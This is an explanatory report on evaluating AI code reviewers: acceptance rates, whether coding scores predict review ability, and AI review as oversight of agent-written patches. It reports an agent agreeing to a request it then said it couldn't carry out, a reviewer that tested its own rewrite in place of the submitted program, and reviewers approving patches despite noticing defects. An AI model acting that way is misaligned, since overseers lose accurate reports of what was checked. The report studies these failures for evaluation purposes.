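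Such a filter may remove valuable comments that take longer to act on. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports resolution rates of 36% to 43% for comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. Engineers were less likely to resolve comments about design right away, since these often need broader changes or more discussion.

Lin and colleagues tested similar filters on CodeRabbit's comments. Their best model flagged 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. At CodeRabbit's overall rejection rate, these figures imply that the filter would also hide about half of the comments developers accepted or discussed.

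A third way to measure acceptance is to check whether the reviewer's proposed code ends up in the project. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 113,684 comments containing replacement code, from 300 projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit brought the line closer to the suggested version than to the original, and the change was still there when the pull request was merged.

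| Study | Comments included | Accepted from AI (%) | Accepted from people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit comments with a reply | 36.4 | Not measured |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | Comments at Atlassian in one week | 38.7 | 44.5 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Comments with replacement code | 16.6 | 56.5 |

The gap between AI and people is much larger in the last row, partly because they use replacement code differently. People included it in 21% of the conversations they started, and agents included it in 57% of theirs. People may include replacement code mainly when the edit is simple and they are sure it is right.

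This measure also counts some good comments as failures. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a response. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem another way.

### Precision without recall

Suppose one tool reviews the patch that turns blank birthdays into today's date, and comments only that a variable has a confusing name. The author renames the variable, so the tool's acceptance rate is 100%. A second tool reports the birthday bug and suggests two other improvements. The author fixes the bug but has no time for the improvements, so the second tool's acceptance rate is 33%, even though it is the better reviewer.

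Acceptance gives some indication of precision, because developers tend to reject wrong comments, but not of recall, because they can't accept or reject comments the tool never posted.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also ran RovoDev on 1,468 past pull requests with human review comments. Only 7% of them received at least one comment from the tool that matched a human reviewer's in both place and meaning. As the researchers point out, the tool's other comments may still be useful. But it also failed to raise most of what the human reviewers had noticed, which the 38.7% resolution rate doesn't measure.

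The acceptance rate can also overstate or understate precision. A developer may accept a trivial suggestion because it is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct warning because a release is due that afternoon. Developers can also accept bad advice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research showing that people trust AI suggestions too much and judge code by whether it is readable or plausible rather than correct.

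The presentation of a comment also affects whether developers act on it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained code or came from a manually requested review. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by rewording its comments, without finding any more bugs.

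### Faster decisions

At Atlassian, pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.4 hours from creation to merging, compared with 20.7 hours for those without. They also had fewer human comments, an average of 2.9 instead of 4.5. Atlassian didn't assign pull requests to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Both measures fell significantly across the company after the tool's wider release, which strengthens the case that the tool caused the difference, although something else may have changed at the same time. Fewer human comments could mean that the tool saved reviewers work or that they read less carefully.

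In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) followed 207 GitHub projects, with 1.02 million pull requests, from before AI review to the use of review agents. They found that decisions became faster but quality did not consistently improve. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI review gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that moved quickly to agents. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers saw no significant change.

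Dividing review time by lines of code makes reviews of large changes look fast, and in the two groups that sped up, agents were more often involved in large changes. But reviews in those groups were also less likely to last more than two days when an agent started them or several agents took part, so the measure probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In these reviews, the agent usually posted a summary and a person added one short comment. After one such comment, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," the project merged the change.

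The study measures quality by counting warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a very large change, rather than bugs. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people, and in 78% to 94% of those with AI involvement, depending on the type of project and how people and AI worked together. Most of the difference came from one sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A tool that automatically reviews every change will nearly always trigger it. The result is therefore not evidence that AI made reviews better or that more bugs got through.

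### When an agent wrote the code

These acceptance rates are meaningful only if somebody understands each change well enough to judge the comments on it. The developer who dismissed the endless-loop warning knew how the server worked, and the one who declined to add error handling knew that the code was a prototype. When an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody who understands it that well. In popular projects, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than assessments of the code.

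The same AI product often writes and reviews a pull request. In August 2026, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb reported that 208,145 of the 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review had a review from the product that wrote them. Copilot reviewed 96% of the AI-reviewed pull requests it had written. The first AI review typically arrived within minutes.

There is no clear sign that products review their own pull requests more leniently. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q posted 58% to 65% more comments on average on their own pull requests than on others, mainly because a few of their own received very many comments. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and more comments don't necessarily make a review more accurate.

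A reviewer's output also depends on which agent wrote the code. CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's, so an acceptance rate measured on one agent's code may not apply to another's. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't tell whether people had also reviewed these changes, and they didn't check whether the comments were correct. They recommend treating acceptance as a sign of how authors respond, not as a measure of precision.

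An agent's reply is also weaker evidence of acceptance than a developer's. In their study of 300 projects, Zhong and colleagues describe a pull request in which a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create one. A method that relies on replies, like the one used for CodeRabbit, could count the agent's first answer as acceptance.

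Checking the code avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the comment was right. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent had reviewed agent-written code. Of these, 30.9% led to a related change, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed human-written code. In 94% of the 928, the agent was reviewing its own code. If it misunderstood the task when writing the code, it may make the same mistake when reviewing it, and a change made in response could repeat the error.

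## Whether a score on one task predicts another

SWE-bench Verified contains only repairs, so a score of 97% on it is not enough to conclude that an agent is good at software engineering in general, or that it can be trusted to judge other people's code as well as write its own.

Some writers make the opposite claim with as little support. Kumar states that the ability to evaluate code is "not predicted by generation benchmark scores". The blog post *What Do Agentic SWE Benchmarks Actually Measure?* concludes that even benchmarks with the same label test "fundamentally different underlying capabilities". To test either claim, researchers need to score the same models on both tasks and compare the rankings. Few have done so, and the grader can affect the result as much as the models do.

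### Different tasks under the same label

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite are mostly bug fixes, while those in FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench are mostly new features. Six agent set-ups, three with Claude models and three with Alibaba's Qwen models, each attempted every task, for a total of 14,922 runs.

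The researchers compared the tasks' reference patches on three scales:

- Spread is the share of the project's folders that the patch reaches.
- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and removed lines. A fix for `parse_date` that adds nine lines and removes one scores 0.9. Despite the name, the scale doesn't measure whether the code does anything new.
- Centrality combines four measures of the code that the patch changes: how much of the project depends on it, how much it depends on, how often programmers have recently edited it, and how large and complex it is.

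Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three scales, and the two bug-fix benchmarks differed on all three. Some of these differences come from how the tasks were built. FeatureBench, for example, deletes code from a working project and asks the agent to restore it, so nearly every line in its reference patches is an addition.

An agent's 70% on one benchmark and 60% on another therefore measure different work, even if both benchmarks are labelled "bug fixing". The work may differ only slightly, though, because the researchers treated two benchmarks as different once the standardised difference between them reached 0.2, which statisticians usually call small.

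Different tasks can draw on the same ability, so the blog post's conclusion doesn't follow. For example, the same pupils would probably do best on tests of two-digit and five-digit multiplication. Shayanfar and colleagues measured the reference patches, not the agents' abilities, and none of the five benchmarks tests code review.

Their runs also give a little evidence that the tasks have something in common. In all six set-ups, solved tasks tended to have lower Spread and Centrality than unsolved ones, though the associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the tasks came from FEA-Bench, so differences between benchmarks may explain part of the pattern.

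A score on one benchmark is weaker evidence of general programming ability when a company has trained its model for that benchmark. Shayanfar and colleagues cite research in which optimising a model for one coding benchmark brought only limited gains on others.

### Comparing a review score with a repair score

Kumar's claim that review lags behind code generation comes from SWE-PRBench. He ran the eight models on only 100 of its 350 pull requests. In his results table, the models found 21% to 31% of the human-flagged issues from the diff alone, but in his summary he gives the range as 15% to 31%.

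Kumar contrasts this with the best models' scores on repair benchmarks, which he puts at around 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 23% on SWE-Bench Pro. The review score is well below the first figure and above the second. Neither comparison means much, because the repair scores are based on hidden tests, while Kumar's review scores depend on GPT-5.2's judgment of whether a model's comments match the human ones. Harder tasks or a stricter judge could lower a score without any change in the models.

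Kumar also gives no coding scores for his eight models, so his data can't show whether coding scores predict review scores. The models, which he calls "frontier", range from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as Sonnet 4.6, but the top four models were too close to separate statistically, so this is at most weak evidence that reviewing doesn't follow general strength.

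The experiment also tested whether more context helps by giving each model three versions of a pull request to review. The shortest had the diff and a summary, the next added information about the surrounding code, and the fullest also added outlines of the tests. All eight models scored lower with the fullest version than with the shortest. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a combined score that rewards correct findings and penalises invented ones. Kumar thinks the models lost track of the changed lines among the other code and recommends showing reviewers only the diff.

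That advice goes beyond the evidence. All three versions were very short, at about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). The average pull request in the benchmark adds 218 lines and removes 63, which could fill that space by itself, and Kumar's software left out any file that didn't fit. The result may apply only to packing excerpts into a small prompt, and not to an agent that can open files when it needs them. In SWR-Bench, nearly half of the false alarms that researchers inspected came from misunderstanding the surrounding code, which is a reason to give reviewers more access to it.

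### A grader that ranked GPT-5 last

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 models on seven tasks, including code generation and code review. GPT-5 came first in code generation, with 89.9%, and last in review, with 26.9%. Gemma-3-27B, a small open model from Google, came first in review, with 31.7%, and twentieth in code generation. Taken at face value, these rankings would be strong evidence that writing and reviewing code are separate abilities.

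The grading probably explains this. Each model saw one section of a diff and wrote a comment on it. GPT-4o compared that comment with the earliest human comment on the same section and graded it from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (identical). The researchers multiplied the grade by 20, so a completely unrelated comment scores 20%. Gemma's 31.7% is an average grade of about 1.6 and GPT-5's 26.9% is about 1.3, so the first- and last-place models differ by only about a quarter of a grade.

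A valid comment about a different problem therefore gets the lowest grade. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 often writes detailed, high-quality comments and may lose marks for going beyond what the human reviewer wrote.

The table uses their published scores to show how well code generation predicts each of the other tasks, measured by rank correlation across all 26 models. Vulnerability detection appears twice because the researchers tested it in two ways.

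| Other task | How answers are graded | Rank correlation with code generation |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a program's input or output | Running code | 0.76 |
| Translating between Python and Java | Running code | 0.72 |
| Labelling a vulnerable function and its repaired version, shown together | Known answers | 0.69 |
| Writing tests | Share of the code that the tests run | 0.56 |
| Summarising a function | GPT-4o's rating | 0.24 |
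| Labelling a single function as vulnerable or safe | Known answers | 0.11 |
| Reviewing a change | GPT-4o's rating of similarity to one human comment | 0.04 |

Code generation scores predict scores fairly well on the tasks graded by running code, but poorly or not at all on the two tasks graded by GPT-4o. Some of the translation problems also appear in the code generation test, which probably raises the correlation between those two tasks. With 26 models, the true correlation between code generation and review could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.42, even if we treat models from the same company as independent. The review scores are too close together, and depend too much on one person's comment, to show either that GPT-5 is a bad reviewer or that coding ability is irrelevant to review.

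The two vulnerability tests are more informative because their answers don't depend on how a comment is worded. They are also closer to code review than translation is, because the model has to judge someone else's code. But one has a correlation of 0.69 and the other 0.11.

A likely reason is that most models were close to guessing when they saw only one function. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to 70%, and guessing would get about 50%. If most of the differences between models are luck, the ranking won't match any other ranking, whether or not the tasks share an ability. When the models saw both versions, the share of pairs they labelled correctly ranged from 9% to 91%, which leaves much more room for real differences. But someone reviewing a new feature has no repaired version for comparison.

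### Models reviewing their own programs

Giving one model both jobs on the same program avoids some of these problems. In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), five models wrote 250 programs for 50 prompts. An automated checker proved that 90 of the programs had a vulnerability by calculating an input that would trigger it.

Many of the faults concerned memory. A typical program requests space for n four-byte numbers. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the total is 2³² + 4 bytes, which is too large for a 32-bit number and wraps around to 4. The program then has space for only one number and overwrites the memory beyond it.

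Blain and Noiseux gave the vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. One of the 90 requests timed out, and the models flagged 70 of the other 89 programs (78.7%). GPT-4o had the lowest rate (12 of 18) and Mistral Large the highest (17 of 17). The researchers conclude that models contain knowledge of these faults but fail to use it when writing code.

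However, they report no control with safe programs, and asking for a security review may itself prompt the model to report a problem. Without a false alarm rate, we can't tell how much of the 78.7% comes from recognizing unsafe programs and how much from a general tendency to object.

TREAT shows that a model's tendency to flag code as vulnerable can be very strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions when it saw them one at a time, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 87% of the safe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 69% of the vulnerable functions and, by the same calculation, about 75% of the safe ones. In Blain and Noiseux's experiment, the same model flagged 68% of the vulnerable programs it had written itself. The prompts and programs were different from TREAT's, so its false alarm rate may have been lower. If it wasn't, the 68% is no evidence that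 the model could tell its vulnerable programs from safe ones.

As a rough control, the researchers could have mixed the vulnerable programs with the 88 of the 250 in which the checker found nothing wrong. Programs with a confirmed repair would have been better, because some of the 88 might have had faults the checker couldn't detect. If the models had flagged only one in ten of the control programs, the experiment would be good evidence that they can recognise faults they don't avoid when writing code.

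Blain and Noiseux also contrast the 78.7% of vulnerable programs that models recognised with the 55.8% of programs written by models that were vulnerable. These percentages measure different things, and the second comes from a later experiment with ten times as many prompts and a partly different set of models. A more relevant result is that telling the original five models to write secure code lowered their vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The researchers founded the company that makes the checker and have an interest in showing that such instructions aren't enough.

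A similar problem affects *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek-V3 judged whether solutions to contest problems were correct. It judged people's solutions less accurately as the problems became harder, but judged its own more accurately on the hardest problems. The researchers take this as a sign that the model can recognise its mistakes. But DeepSeek-V3 gets more of the hardest problems wrong, so a judge that always answered "incorrect" would also be more accurate on them.

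*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has one model solve a medium or hard LiveCodeBench problem and a second model review the solution without running it. Hidden tests grade the program before and after the review, so any difference comes from the reviewer. However, the reviewer has to return a complete program rather than comments, so a model that programs well could succeed by ignoring the submission and solving the problem from scratch. The result would then combine programming and reviewing ability, which the comparison needs to separate.

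### The case for a shared ability

Writing and reviewing code probably require some of the same skills. A reviewer has to follow what the code does to notice that a patch records today's date as everyone's birthday, and a programmer has to do the same to write the code correctly. The high correlations between tasks on LiveCodeBench are consistent with this, as are TREAT's results for tasks graded by running code.

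As models have improved at coding, they have also improved at finding bugs. Claude Opus 5 scores roughly 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 both on SWE-bench Verified and on the CRBugBench bugs that human reviewers had caught. Two models from one company are too few to establish a general rule, but models don't gain points on CRBugBench for sounding like a human reviewer.

As on LiveCodeBench, mixing weak and strong models probably raises TREAT's correlations. Among the ten best code generators in TREAT, the correlation between code generation and labelling pairs of functions falls from 0.69 to 0.44, and that between code generation and translation from 0.72 to 0.64. Ten models are too few to measure either correlation precisely.

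Some abilities also seem to develop separately. In *Coding Triangle*, models that solved more problems also explained them better, but they weren't consistently better at writing tests that exposed other people's wrong solutions. Even giving the models a correct human explanation of the problem didn't significantly improve those tests. This matters for code review because a good reviewer often has to think of an input that makes a program fail.

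Training may also favour one ability over another. *Review Beats Planning* (2026) pairs a 14-billion-parameter coding specialist with a 32-billion-parameter general model that reviews its programs. The reviews raised the score by 9.8 percentage points on an extended version of HumanEval, but by only 2.3 points on a benchmark with less detailed specifications. The researchers suggest that the general model is better at finding bugs and the specialist at writing code. However, the reviewer is also more than twice as large, and its size alone could explain its contribution.

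A perfect correlation between programming and review scores would show which models review better than others, but even the best of them might not review well enough to be trusted. In TREAT, GPT-5 wrote correct programs 89.9% of the time, ten points more than any other model, but it was wrong about a third of the time when it was shown a single function and asked whether it was vulnerable.

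## Code review as oversight: catching wrong patches that look right

A reviewer that assists a colleague is still useful if it spots one bug in `parse_date` and misses another, and someone else may catch the second bug later. An overseer's approval replaces a person's check, so a wrong patch that it approves goes into the project without anyone else looking at it. When AI agents audited SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI, a researcher made the final decision, but a project that lets an AI reviewer approve patches alone has no person in that role.

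In code review, missed errors matter most, particularly in plausible wrong patches, which look right or pass the available tests. Tests can stop the other wrong patches before review.

### Two reviewers and 1,000 patches

Suppose that agents submit 1,000 patches, of which 50 are wrong, and that a project can choose between two AI reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
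| False alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong patches caught | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong patches missed | 10 | 20 |
| Correct patches rejected | 95 | about 10 |
| Precision | 30% | 76% |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

B has a much higher F1 but misses twice as many wrong patches. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, which doesn't suit an overseer, because a false alarm may take a maintainer ten minutes to check while a miss may corrupt every user's address book.

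Choosing A over B prevents 10 misses but adds about 85 false alarms, or 8.6 for each miss prevented. A is therefore the better overseer if a miss is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes a maintainer ten minutes, preventing one miss takes just under an hour and a half.

F1 also depends on how many of the patches are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same two reviewers would tie at 0.73. If 500 were wrong, A would lead by 0.84 to 0.75. A could therefore rank first on a benchmark where half the patches are wrong, while B would have the better F1 on a project with few wrong patches. Recall and the false alarm rate don't have this problem, because recall is calculated only from wrong patches and the false alarm rate only from correct ones.

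### From CriticGPT to a deployed reviewer

OpenAI was already using AI reviewers to support human checks in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It was meant to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT was trained on those ratings, so if the raters missed a bug, ChatGPT could learn to write more bugs.

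OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code to create programs with known faults, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. It asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed code on their own. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent problems than they did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People who started from CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported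 fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did by itself. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who used CriticGPT's critiques outperformed those who didn't 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also found that the critic caught serious problems in some ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique and the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down this far only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

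CriticGPT read short programs and couldn't explore a repository. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer, trained as part of the Codex models, that can search a whole repository and run code. By October 2025 it reviewed every pull request at OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

Its developers chose to give up some recall for higher precision, because they expected people to stop using a noisy reviewer. They wanted each comment to have a high expected value, which they calculate as:

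P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Suppose a correct warning about a patch saves 60 minutes, checking any warning takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A warning is worth posting if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. That threshold might be reasonable when a person will read the patch anyway.

If the reviewer's approval replaces that reading, a bug it doesn't report may reach users and take ten hours to fix. Using 600 minutes instead of 60 in the formula makes a warning worth posting even if it has only a 2.5% chance of being right. The formula therefore justifies many more warnings from a reviewer used for oversight than from one used as an assistant, as long as people still check them.

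OpenAI has the opposite priority when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the automated checks used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise some false alarms. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

### Patches that had already passed the tests

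*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested reviewers on plausible but wrong patches that nobody had planted. The study used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All 90 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

Of the 55 wrong patches, 52 failed a stronger set of tests called SWE-ABS. For each of the other three, the researchers found an input that the human fix handled and the patch didn't. Such patches are common. The researchers report that the stronger tests reject 18.6% of 14,446 agent patches that had passed the original tests, although some of these rejections may be too strict.

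Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Each model had the issue and the project with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the hidden tests or the human fix. It was told to reject a patch only if the patch missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

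| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Miss rate (%) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | False alarm rate (%) | Cost per review (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 67 | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 47 | 2 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 45 | 2 | 6 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 65 | 2 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 60 | 3 | 9 | 2.7 |
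| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 49 | 3 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 78 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 64 | 7 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 51 | 4 | 11 | 0.8 |

Even the best setting approved 25 of the 55 wrong patches. At the same rates, it would miss about 23 of the 50 wrong patches in the example above and raise about 54 false alarms, more of each than Reviewer B. But the test included only 35 correct patches, so the actual false alarm rate could be from about 2% to 19%.

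More effort helped, but the useful amount depended on the model. Opus made nearly all its gains between low and medium effort, while Haiku and Sonnet improved more between medium and high. At low effort, Opus gave 18 verdicts without any recorded reasoning, and all 18 were approvals, including six of wrong patches.

Changing the model can be cheaper than raising the effort. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the wrong patches and Opus at medium rejected 29, but Haiku's reviews cost 8% as much. Haiku also rejected four correct patches, compared with two for Opus, and sometimes returned a verdict that the software couldn't read. The sample is too small to tell whether the two are equally good.

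The miss rates may also be too high, because the stronger tests can check for behaviour the issue doesn't require. After the experiment, a Claude model judged that this was the case for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Without those 32, Opus at high effort approved 8 of 23 wrong patches (35%) and Haiku at high effort approved 11 (48%). The model judged that only six patches violated a clear requirement, and Opus approved one of them at medium and high effort. One model's judgments aren't enough to establish which approvals were mistakes, but they make the 45% estimate uncertain.

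Reviewers often noticed the defect and approved the patch anyway. Across all nine settings, they produced 495 reviews of wrong patches. According to the models that Shen and colleagues used to classify the comments, 257 of these reviews named the tested defect, but only 146 of the 257 rejected the patch. Some of the other 111 approvals may have been right, if the issue didn't require the tested behaviour. In the rest, the reviewer found the bug but misjudged how much it mattered.

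In 18 of the 27 false alarms, the reviewer described a real defect that the human fix also has. A maintainer might want to know about it, even though the benchmark counts the patch as correct.

Opus, the only model tested for contamination, approved wrong patches more often when it remembered the human fix, even though it could have compared the patch with that fix. For 38 of 67 issues, it could reproduce from the issue text alone every changed line of the human fix that wasn't already in the issue. At high effort, it approved 57% of the wrong patches for those issues, compared with 31% for the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may have accepted patches that resembled the remembered fix without checking them against the issue. The remembered issues may also have been harder to review.

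Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that puts every change through an AI review, but their results are hardly favorable to that approach. They registered their plan for Opus before its reviews began. They corrected 11 of the 90 labels afterwards, but the corrections didn't change which hypotheses held.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A project might ask a reviewer to explain its verdict to make it more careful. Jin and Chen reported that this made models reject many more correct programs. Farrag repeated their experiment in November with six newer models, each from a different company (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 2026). The models reviewed 424 correct and 612 buggy programs, each a short piece of Python or Java with a written requirement.

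Each model reviewed every program with three instructions. The first asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a fix as well. The false alarm rate rose from 10.6% with the first instruction to 14.0% with the second and 16.0% with the third. The miss rate hardly changed, at 1.0% with the first and 0.8% with the third.

About two-thirds of those false alarms disappear when the labels are corrected. Farrag followed up the rejections and found that 79 of the supposedly correct programs failed on valid inputs. The original tests had missed these failures partly because one of the three Python collections contained test code that never ran its checks, so every program that loaded had passed. With corrected labels, the false alarm rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because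 Farrag looked for wrong labels mainly among the programs that reviewers had rejected.

The longer review gave developers an explanation and a fix they could check. When a reviewer correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time, according to model judges, and its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. For 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, Farrag estimates that asking for an explanation and fix would add about two false alarms and produce nine working repairs. That is probably a good trade if the reviewer is meant to help developers, but an overseer that only has to approve or reject would catch almost no additional bugs with the longer review.

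Reviewers missed about 1% of the buggy programs in Farrag's study but at least 45% of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models and instructions, but the faults also differed. Farrag's buggy programs were short, came with a clear requirement and failed their tests, so running those tests would have found them without a reviewer. The Django patches belonged to a large project and had already passed the tests for their task. A low miss rate on ordinary bugs is therefore little evidence that a reviewer will catch bugs that tests miss.

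A reviewer that can run code may not test the program it is reviewing. In a smaller experiment, Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 of the programs with permission to run them. It approved none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran any commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. A successful run showed that the fix worked, but not that the original program was faulty.

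### Reviews that repair and reviews that break

An automated system can also let the reviewer change the code, and then a mistaken objection can damage a working program. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the July 2026 study of contest solutions, makes it possible to count this damage. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 LiveCodeBench problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. A repair turns a failing solution into a passing one, and a regression does the reverse.

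| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Repairs | Regressions | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

The final score isn't enough to judge the reviews. In the last row, Claude's reviews of its own work repaired three programs and broke three others, which left the score unchanged.

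How much a review helped depended heavily on which model wrote the program. A reviewer could fix at most 33 failing programs by GPT-5.5 and at most 10 by Claude. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 12% of the ones that had passed. In one case, it replaced a working solution with a different algorithm that failed.

An overseer that could only approve or reject would have left those 13 working programs intact but wrongly rejected them. The instructions may also have encouraged rewriting, because every review had to end with a complete program. At least one repair did not involve finding a bug, as Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading GPT-5.5's program.

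### Errors that writer and reviewer share

The share of all submitted patches that are wrong and get through is:

P(writer makes an error) × P(reviewer misses it, given that this writer made it)

The second probability can be much higher than the reviewer's miss rate on a general collection of bugs. For example, a model that uses today's date as the default for missing dates will probably miss the error in its own patch that sets blank birthdays to today. Agents also check their work before submitting it, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones the writer couldn't detect, and a similar reviewer may miss them too.

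The same problem limits the benefit of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong patches and their misses are independent, both will miss 4%, or 2 of the 50 in the example. If they always miss the same patches, all 10 will get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family come close to this because they share their design and training data. It adds that without a separate specification, the reviewer can only check the code "against itself, not against intent".

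In Shen and colleagues' results, Opus and Haiku often approved the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort approved 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort approved 28. If their errors had been independent, they would have approved about 13 of the same patches. They approved 21 of the same patches, so requiring approval from both would still have let through 38% of the wrong patches. Some of those 21 may have been acceptable, which would also make the two models agree. Repeating the review with the same model may help even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, none of its verdicts changed.

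Reviews by models from different companies also overlap in the errors they find, though perhaps less than reviews by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 Korean-language documents, a third of them code, and plant 150 errors in them. Two reviews by the same model shared between 52% and 62% of the errors that either had found. A Claude review and one by a model from another company shared 37% to 46%.

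In Song's main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. In the documents where the pairs could be compared, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come as much from using a stronger model as from using a different one. If the two reviewers had the same individual scores but missed errors independently of each other, they would have found about 96 errors, more than the 85 the mixed pair found.

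Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. If this is also true of code review, choosing two of the best available models will provide less protection than their separate scores suggest.

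A model can still catch many of its own mistakes on review. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing contest programs. It also repaired three of Claude's ten failures, the same number as Claude did, but ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion about whether a different model makes a better reviewer.

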